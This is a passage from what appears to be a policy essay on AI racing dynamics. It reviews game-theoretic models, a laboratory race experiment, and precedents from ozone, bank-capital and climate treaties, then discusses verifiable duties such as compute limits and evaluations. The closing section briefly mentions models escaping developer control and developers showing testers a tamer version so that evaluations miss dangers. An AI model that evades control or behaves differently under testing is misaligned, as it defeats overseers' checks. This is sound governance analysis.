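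Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay, so it can race in secret for that long before its rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Whatever the delay, firms race at low hazard and can sustain pacing at high hazard. At intermediate hazard, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

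In their formula, firms can tolerate a much longer delay in detecting cheating when the disaster rate is higher. With α, β and *g* as before and their discount rate of 3, the tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a constant disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. So the less dangerous the parties think AI is, the faster they need to detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

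The 2016 model and this one seem to disagree about whether transparency helps because they describe different situations. In the 2016 model teams choose once, and information about a rival helps a team decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas here the contest continues and the prospect of being found out makes cheating less attractive. An AI agreement would resemble the continuing contest as long as its parties could still catch up with one that cheated, and the single choice once they could not.

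The model leaves out some of the hardest problems because it assumes that firms agree on how dangerous their systems are and where the safety threshold lies. Real developers and governments disagree about both. A government that puts the danger in the lowest range will see no reason to pace its development, even with perfect inspection.

### Separating the motives to race

Developers can go too fast because each wants the commercial prize and because each ignores part of the harm it might cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much each cause contributes. Gan models labs that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when an AI system first automates machine learning engineering and ends when one first surpasses human scientists in every field.

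Three competing labs spend 50 per cent on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a rule that sets one share for all three and maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The 18-month and 75 per cent figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than predict real risks.

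Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the cost of earning money later. For a competing lab, the requirement is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the requirement under the common rule. The first term is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second term is the contest for the prize.

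Removing one motive at a time shows how they interact.

| Motives at work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% |
| Contest only | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 of the 69 points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

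These shares depend on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger motive. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate should therefore care more about making developers answer for the harm they cause than about the prize, and the order reverses for someone who thinks it is extreme.

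Gan's measure of the contest has a weakness. He sets the contest's strength so that the model reproduces labs spending 50 per cent on research, so he attributes to the contest whatever the other motives cannot explain. The model leaves out revenue from customers and competition from abroad, both of which might also make labs hurry. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest can reproduce the assumed research share.

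The finding about restraint by one company is more useful for an agreement. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. The number of competitors also matters, as it did in the 2016 model. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four or five.

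Open publication has a very different effect from knowing where rivals stand. If every lab immediately published all its capability discoveries, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, even with no rule in place. Gan admits that real releases come late and leave much out, and that foreign rivals could also use them.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the accord does not restrict research spending. Gan does not model the possibility that an auditor's objections could delay a release, which would slow a lab down. He acknowledges that the model cannot show how well the audits would work.

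If every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent of computing power. With the common rule and the same share for safety, the chance would be 4.1 per cent. An accord could thus substantially increase safety work and still lose part of the benefit, because labs that feel safer go faster.

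### A moratorium out of self-interest, or a race to deploy first

Researchers have also modelled the contest between states and reached opposite conclusions. Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead two rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University and the American University of the Middle East, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that rational rivals will rush to deploy a powerful AI system even when they expect to end up worse off.

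In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses or races. A system built by a state that paused is safe, and one built by a state that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states an amount *C*. Two equally capable states whose race the winner takes entirely, and who are fairly sure that the more capable side will win, face the following situation according to the model's formulas:

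- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The middle range is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Sharing the gains makes a moratorium easier. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. But if one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the state behind prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses is its only good chance of winning. An agreement that satisfies the leader could then fail because it offers too little to the state behind.

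Invented numbers can illustrate Tan's argument. Suppose a system, if safe, is worth 50 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is unsafe and causes a disaster in which each side loses 200. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The side that lets its rival deploy expects −0.2 × 200 = −40. Both results are losses, but deploying is 30 points better. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the results would be −170 and −200, and deploying would still be 30 points better. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the difference because both sides suffer the same loss whoever deploys. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the possible disaster gets worse.

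Confidence in one's own safety work makes the problem worse. If each side thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, then deploying first also seems to reduce the risk of disaster. The larger the disaster would be, the stronger this reason to deploy first becomes. A developer that worries a great deal about catastrophe could therefore be the keenest to race.

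The two papers differ over whether a party's own restraint reduces the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does. If both states pause, the danger disappears, and if only one pauses, it falls a little, from 15 to about 12 per cent in the example of equal states. Tan compares deploying now with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system now, so in his comparison waiting does not reduce the danger. He considers only the two rows of the payoff table in which B is lax.

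Tan defends this choice by distinguishing his model from one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. They study the moment before a race begins, when both sides can still choose to cooperate, and they also find that a large enough shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. But he also assumes that systems become safer the longer developers work on them, so both sides would face less danger if both waited. His result therefore shows what happens when neither side believes that the other will wait, but not that such trust is impossible. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leader slow down while its rival is still far from deployment. But he warns that near the end of the race, a laggard might learn from the same monitoring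 that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response.

There is little evidence on whether the US and China are already in Tan's situation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win, and that a rival might then overtake the US, the competition might start a war, or humans might lose control of AI. If they are right, Tan's assumption about the rival does not hold for these two countries. Roussel and colleagues mention a counterpoint from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. However, a company's plans are weak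 evidence of what its government wants.

Roussel and colleagues also claim that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summits and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they do not show that any government puts that harm at 1.6 times the benefit of winning, or at any other number. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper describes the present room for a moratorium as limited.

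### A laboratory race

The models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people actually did in a race. The researchers recruited participants through the online research platform Prolific and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Each participant played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of experimental money.

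Choosing Unsafe increased a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

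The evidence for an effect of falling behind comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that position also mattered is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. The study's title therefore claims more than the data support.

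Few of these results transfer directly to states and firms. Like most student experiments, the game was short, its stakes were small, and individuals decided alone. Governments and companies decide over years, through boards, ministries and lawyers, and have reputations to protect. The risk in the game was also private, so neither player could cause a disaster for the other. Without the shared danger that turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, the experiment cannot show whether people would restrain themselves to avoid a common catastrophe. It also cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition, because every participant had a rival.

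The imitation finding is the most likely to apply outside the experiment, since people in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also copy their partner's last move. If AI developers do the same, one company's visible shortcut could spread to the others even if none of them is especially willing to take risks. The weaker finding about position agrees with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which whoever is behind has the strongest reason to break a pause. Both are reasons to ask what an AI agreement offers the developer or state in second place, although an experiment with online volunteers cannot show how large that offer would have to be.

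## Writing terms that raise a standard: what earlier treaties did

A developer in a race may stay lax because it does better that way whatever its rival does, or because it doubts that its rival will be strict. The terms of an agreement can change both. Negotiators decide who has to join before the duties begin, what countries lose by staying out, who receives money or lighter duties, and how the duties tighten later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has strong terms on all four points and is the best evidence that an agreement can raise a standard.

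### The first cuts under the Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, and related chemicals called halons in fire extinguishers. Both thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original treaty text, given in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set limits on both for industrialised countries.

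| From | Limit on yearly consumption |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs at 100% of the 1986 level |
| January 1992 | Halons at 100% of the 1986 level |
| July 1993 | CFCs at 80% of the 1986 level |
| July 1998 | CFCs at 50% of the 1986 level |

The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could apply these limits using the records of its chemical plants and customs offices, without inspecting refrigerators. The treaty also weights each chemical by the damage it does, with CFC-11 counting as 1 and CFC-115 as 0.6. The limit applies to the weighted total, so a country could keep using one CFC if it cut another by enough.

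Production limits were looser than consumption limits. When a country had to cut its consumption to 80 per cent of the 1986 level, it could still produce up to 90 per cent of what it made in 1986. When consumption had to fall to half, it could produce up to 65 per cent. The extra production was meant to supply developing countries' basic needs and to let producers concentrate output in fewer plants.

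### Who had to join, and what outsiders lost

The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, and the ratifying parties had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, so eleven small countries could not have started it. The US and the European Community were the largest users, so neither had to fear being bound while the other stayed out. The US ratified in April 1988. The Community and seven of its member states deposited their ratifications on 16 December 1988, two weeks before the earliest possible starting date. By 1 January 1989 the Community and 29 states had joined, and the duties took effect on schedule.

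The treaty restricted trade with states that had not joined. Within a year, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those states. They then had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, ban imports of those too, and consider whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. The treaty also discouraged exports to outsiders, because from 1993 a party could no longer subtract those sales when it calculated its own consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to an outsider would have to report 100 tonnes rather than 80.

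These rules made staying out less attractive and stopped producers from escaping the limits by moving abroad. Members also had a selfish reason to apply them, since a ban on cheap imports protected their own companies. Many sanctions instead hurt the country that imposes them. A country that hadn't joined could still avoid the import bans if the parties found that it obeyed the same limits and reported its data.

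### Who received help

The trade limits worked best against countries that needed to import CFCs or sell goods containing them, but a large developing country could build its own plants and supply its own market. Neither China nor India appears in the list of signatures and accessions that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in March 1990.

The 1987 text let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay each cut by ten years, provided they stayed below that figure. The allowance was generous, since a country with a billion people could have used up to 300,000 tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the world used in 1986. The text committed countries only to "facilitate" financial aid, without naming an amount.

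At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur when they give up the chemicals. Economists call such transfers side payments. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, as China did in 1991 and India in 1992. At the same meeting, the parties changed the voting rules so that a decision to tighten the limits would need a majority among developing countries as well as among the rest. This gave poorer states some control over their future duties.

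### How the duties tightened

Starting in 1990, the parties had to assess the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. If the evidence justified deeper cuts in a chemical already on the list, they could adopt an adjustment. They had to seek consensus first, but a two-thirds majority could decide as a last resort if it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice. The parties have always reached consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it.

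Even the original schedule made the stricter limit the default. The cut to 50 per cent would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

The parties used the procedure quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC consumption in industrialised countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought that date forward to the start of 1996 and moved the halon phase-out to 1994. A 50 per cent limit on CFCs set for 1998 had become a ban that took effect two and a half years earlier. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010.

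Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Amendments also take effect more slowly than adjustments, as dates in a United Nations handbook show. The Copenhagen adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, while the London amendment of June 1990 did not enter into force until August 1992. The parties have nevertheless amended the treaty five times, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

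### Whether producers would have moved anyway

These steps raised the written standard, but how much they changed practice depends on what governments and companies were already doing. The treaty's preamble notes that some governments had already taken measures against CFCs, and the US had banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. In March 1988, before the treaty was in force, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

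The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with countries acting in their own interest, and that the Montreal Protocol may at first have been more symbolic than cooperative. American estimates from the time support them. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the US about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits on that scale even if no other country made cuts, so by its estimates the US was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

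The producers' behaviour can also support the opposite conclusion, since they may have moved early because they expected the treaty, which would make their early movement partly its effect. DuPont had set aside its research on substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and, with strict regulation looking unlikely, nobody had a reason to buy them. A worldwide limit on CFCs created a market for substitutes, so the companies best able to develop them stood to gain from a strict treaty, especially one that kept cheap CFCs from countries outside the treaty out of their markets.

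The case that the treaty raised standards is therefore weakest for the first cuts in rich countries and stronger for what followed. Poorer countries were planning to use more CFCs as more people bought refrigerators, and they gave up the chemicals after being offered time and money. The phase-out also went well beyond what governments had been willing to sign in 1987. This was partly because of new science, since researchers firmly linked the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs only around the time of the treaty. But the adjustment procedure let governments turn the new findings into obligations within a few years.

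### Bank capital: a standard raised among competitors

Bank regulation is a closer parallel to a safety race. A bank's capital, mainly its shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so a bank that holds less of it can lend more cheaply, and a government that requires more than others do puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

Banks' capital ratios declined from the late 1960s (Amrein, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, 2024). After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, so Congress linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement (Cato Institute, *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*). In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US central bank, proposed a minimum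 ratio of 5 per cent to other central bank governors, but they rejected it.

In January 1987 the US and Britain went ahead on their own and announced common rules on bank capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) gave both safety and competition as reasons for them. The deal put pressure on other countries because New York and London were the world's main financial centres, and foreign banks that wanted to expand there would probably have to meet the joint standard. Japanese banks alone had over 35 per cent of London's international banking business, according to the Bank of England's *Japanese banks in London*. Japan joined the arrangement later in 1987. That December the Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main banking countries meet, agreed on a common framework, and the central bank governors adopted it in 1988.

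*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) concludes that agreement came only after the US used its market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo. It argues that American politicians wanted to solve a problem at home and were willing to do it at the expense of foreign banks. On this account, other states agreed because refusing had become less attractive than joining, not because they had discovered a shared interest in safety.

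The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Ordinary company loans counted at full value, home mortgages at half, and the government bonds of rich countries at zero. A bank with 100 million dollars in each of these three types of asset therefore had risk-weighted assets of 150 million and needed 12 million in capital.

The definition of capital included concessions that encouraged governments to join, although none received money for doing so. American and British banks could count some long-term debt as capital, Swiss banks their hidden reserves, and Japanese banks 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shares. When Tokyo's stock market fell after 1990, Japanese banks therefore lost part of their capital.

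### Whether bank capital rose

Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence for the Basel Committee in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*. The average capital ratio of major banks in the G-10, the group of rich countries behind the accord, rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Ratios rose much more in countries that began near or below 8 per cent than in countries that began high.

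That pattern looks more like spreading an existing standard than raising it. Amrein cites Charles Goodhart, the committee's historian, who observed that most banks were already between 7 and 10 per cent when the committee settled on 8. Negotiators had dropped suggestions of 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987. The accord required little new of the best-capitalised banks, including the Swiss.

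Japan is the clearest example of outside pressure raising a standard. In 1986 its finance ministry told banks, including those with foreign branches, to hold capital of at least 4 per cent of their assets, using a stricter definition of capital than the later international accord did. All thirteen large city banks were below that level in 1987, and eight let their ratios fall further during the year. The ministry had no power to punish them, and the banks had blocked earlier attempts to give it stronger rules. The accord gave Japanese regulators the leverage over the banks that they had lacked.

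To find out whether the rules caused banks to hold more capital, researchers usually estimate an equation of this form:

*change in ratio = α × (target ratio − last period's ratio) + chance.*

Here α is the share of the gap that a bank closes in one period. If α is 0.25, a bank at 6 per cent with a target of 10 per cent will add one percentage point in the first year. The researchers then check whether banks close to the legal minimum raise their ratios faster than others. One study of American banks in 1991–93 found that undercapitalised banks added 2 to 8 percentage points a year more than well-capitalised ones. British banks under pressure added 0.44 points a quarter more than others, while the effect in Switzerland was very small.

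Jackson and colleagues do not regard these results as proof. Investors also avoid weak banks, so weak banks might have rebuilt their capital without any rule, and there was no similar group of unregulated banks to compare them with. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior in the Early 1990s* (2008) adds that in the US the accord's effect is hard to separate from that of a banking law passed three years later. The estimate might also be too low, because it starts from 1988 figures and some of the accord's effect may have come earlier. The Bank of England reported in 1987 that Japanese bankers were already paying less attention to the volume of their business because they expected an agreement.

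Banks also learned to work around the rule. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, so a bank could sell its safe loans to investors, keep the risky ones and report the same ratio while taking more risk. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had packaged and sold about $200 billion of non-mortgage loans, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Not all of these sales were meant to avoid the rule, but Jackson and colleagues conclude that for some banks the ratio was beginning to lose its meaning.

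The accord was not a treaty and included no sanctions, but Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s. A likely reason is that a published ratio let investors and foreign regulators compare banks, so a bank below 8 per cent had to pay more to borrow. Informal penalties of this kind work only if outsiders trust the published number.

### Helsinki and Paris: targets without penalties

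The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. It did not restrict trade with outsiders or provide payments to countries with high costs. Britain, Poland and the US stayed out.

All 21 parties met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. Exceeding it by so much suggests that the target was easy to meet. Many had already begun to burn less coal and oil or to clean the smoke from power stations, and emissions in Britain, which was not a party, fell by about a third over the same period. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that countries that ratified had reduced their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. The political scientist Marc Levy had been more favourable, arguing in 1993 that the public tally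 of which governments had accepted the 30 per cent target embarrassed some of them into doing more. If he is right, the effect was concentrated in a few countries, and an average over all parties could easily miss it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has an entry clause that resembles Montreal's. The agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and it met both conditions in less than a year. But joining required little, because each government writes its own pledge. Every five years, parties submit a new pledge that is supposed to go further than the last, and a collective review shows how far the total falls short. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with projections of more than 3°C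 when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered that figure by some unknown amount even without the agreement.

| | Montreal | Basel | Helsinki | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to join | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | The main banking countries | 16 states | 55 parties with 55% of emissions |
| What outsiders lost | Trade in the chemicals and some products | Easy access to New York and London | Nothing | Nothing |
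| Who was helped | Developing countries, with time and money | Several countries, through the definition of capital | Nobody | Developing countries, with climate finance |
| How duties tighten | Binding adjustments | New agreement among supervisors | New treaty | New national pledges |

Four agreements are too few to show which term mattered most. The Montreal Protocol had all of these terms, but it also benefited from cheap substitutes and addressed an easier problem than climate change. Still, the pattern is consistent with the review by Hoffman and colleagues, in which enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature associated with better results.

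### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

The economist Scott Barrett explains why a treaty like Helsinki is the usual result. No world government can force a state to join or stay, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, once each considers how the others would react. Any threat that holds the treaty together must also be one that members would want to carry out.

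Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut a pollutant. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, so without a treaty none do. If all ten cut, each gains 7.5, for a total of 75.

A treaty among all ten countries does not last, because a country that leaves while the other nine keep cutting gets 9, more than it would get by staying. Members continue to have this reason to leave until only three remain. Each of the three gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. The treaty is therefore stable with three members, and the total gain across all ten countries is 22.5, less than a third of what was possible.

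If a cut instead gives each country a benefit of only 0.3, the same reasoning implies that nine of the ten join. They achieve 4.5 out of a possible 5, because there was so little to gain. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties tend to have many members when cooperation adds little, and few when it would add a great deal. Near-universal membership therefore doesn't show that a treaty is deep.

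Trade limits can change this. In the first example, where the benefit is 1, suppose that each outsider loses 0.2 for every country in the treaty, ignoring any losses to members. If all ten countries are in, one that leaves gets 7.2 (9 minus 1.8), which is less than the 7.5 it gets by staying. Full membership is now stable, but it is hard to reach. With seven countries in, an outsider gets 5.6 by staying out and 5.5 by joining. Joining is better only once eight are in, when an outsider gets 6.5 by joining and 6.4 by staying out.

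An entry clause gets the countries past that point. If the duties begin only when nine have ratified, the first eight risk nothing by signing early. The ninth then gets 6.5 if it joins and nothing if it doesn't, and once the treaty is in force, the trade limits bring in the tenth. Barrett regards the Montreal Protocol as a treaty of this kind. Its entry clause made it safe to join early, its trade limits made it costly to stay out, and its payments brought in countries that would still have lost by joining without them.

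### The race with a penalty and an entry clause

The same terms would also change the plain race between developers A and B. The table first adds a penalty of 2 for a party that is lax while the other is strict, then an entry clause under which the rule binds neither party until both accept it.

| Situation | Plain race | With a penalty of 2 | With the penalty and an entry clause |
|---|---|---|---|
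| Both are strict | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A is lax while B is strict | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A accepts the rule and B does not | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are lax | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty gives A the same payoffs as the shared accident risk did, so the race becomes an assurance game. A no longer gains by leaving, but its payoff would still drop from 1 to 0 if it alone became strict. A government could therefore support the rule, believe the penalty will work, and still refuse to go first.

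With the entry clause, accepting the rule can no longer leave A worse off. If B does not accept, the rule does not yet apply and A gets 1, the same as before. If B accepts too, A gets 3. The clause would be useless without the penalty, though, since A could accept the rule, wait for B to comply and then get 4 by breaking it.

An entry clause also gives power to whoever is needed to meet it. If an AI treaty required both the US and China to join, either could delay it indefinitely or demand concessions. If it required neither, its members would be in the position of the strict developer with a lax rival. Montreal solved this by counting consumption rather than states. An AI treaty could count computing power, but so much of it is in two countries that the result might be much the same as requiring both.

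The penalty is harder to copy. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large group could shut out a single country at little cost to itself. With two dominant parties, each would have to punish the other alone. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so it has already used part of its threat. It could offer to ease those limits in return for a stricter standard. That offer would act as a side payment and might appeal to the party in second place.

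### How far AI resembles these cases

AI shares the features that made the earlier agreements manageable at the start. A handful of companies train the most capable models, just as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. The AI companies depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers, and governments can count chips much as they counted tonnes of CFCs. Limiting access to chips could also give countries a reason to join an AI treaty, as the import bans did for Montreal.

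The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal parties could convert different chemicals into one number for the damage they do, but there is no agreed way to score AI models by danger. The amount of computing used in training is easy to state but only loosely related to risk, and developers would have the same reason as the banks to look for whatever the measure leaves out. For example, if a limit covered only initial training, a company could move computing power into later training or into letting the model work longer on each task.

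AI developers also have no equally capable and demonstrably safer product to sell in place of a model they hold back. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, so strict limits on CFCs opened a new market for the company. If researchers found a way to build such a substitute for AI models, the leading developers might begin to lobby for strict rules. Until then, a rule that delays a release costs them revenue and holds up the military or economic advantages that some governments want from AI.

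Technical change is also much faster in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that limits the computing power used in training and raises the limit in steps as conditions are met. He recommends that a new organisation spend a fixed period working out the conditions. He expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet them whether or not the danger had fallen, and he expects that governments might disagree with any expert council about how much danger remained. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had fewer such problems because they only had to agree on how fast to phase out the chemicals.

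An AI limit would also need to be tightened regularly, because better algorithms would keep weakening it. The Montreal Protocol allows up to four years between reviews. Even an adjustment normally takes at least a year, because parties must have six months' notice of a proposal and it binds them only six months after they are told of its adoption. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the limit would be three times too loose by the time the correction took effect. Governments could shorten the delay by writing a yearly reduction into the treaty that applies unless a large majority votes to stop it, the same condition the Montreal Protocol set for its cut to 50 per cent.

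## Choosing duties that can be checked

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could count tonnes of CFCs, but AI has no comparable unit of danger. The drafters of an AI agreement mostly want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, and a foreign government can hardly observe either. It can find out how many chips a company owns far more easily, but that number is a much poorer guide to the danger.

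A duty can fail if parties break it without anyone noticing, or if they all keep it while the danger grows. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on undetected violations. They acknowledge that even perfect proof that a model stayed under some limit would not show whether the limit improves safety.

### Four kinds of duty

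| Duty | What someone measures | Who measures it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Operations used to train a model | Chip owners, cloud companies, inspectors | A permitted model turns out to be dangerous |
| Evaluation with a risk threshold | What a model can do in tests | Developers, private testers, AI safety institutes | The tests miss something, or nobody agrees what a result means |
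| Required process | Whether a company carried out an audit, review or report | Auditors, regulators | The company follows the steps and changes nothing |
| Outcome | Harm or near misses over a period | Companies, users, regulators | The worst harms are too rare to count |

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because the number of operations depends on how many chips run, how fast and for how long. Drafters often measure computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 operations (FLOP) in about 56 hours, while 16 H100s would need four years. An agreement with a limit at that level can therefore ignore small clusters, but inspectors who visit a large data centre once a month could easily miss a violation.

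Choosing the limit is harder. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used in a model's initial training or to include its later training and use. Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

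Evaluations measure something much closer to what drafters care about. Testers ask a model to do something dangerous, and the agreement sets out what must happen if the model succeeds. But results can change when testers word their questions differently. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well, for instance, and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Negotiators would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

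They would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials will need to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted several proposals for controlling AI, want developers to show that a model is safe, as in other high-risk industries. But they concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

A rival government also needs to know that the tests were honest. Testing a model's public version from abroad is a poor substitute for access. As Baker and colleagues point out, it reveals nothing about models that a developer uses only in-house, and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a tamer version.

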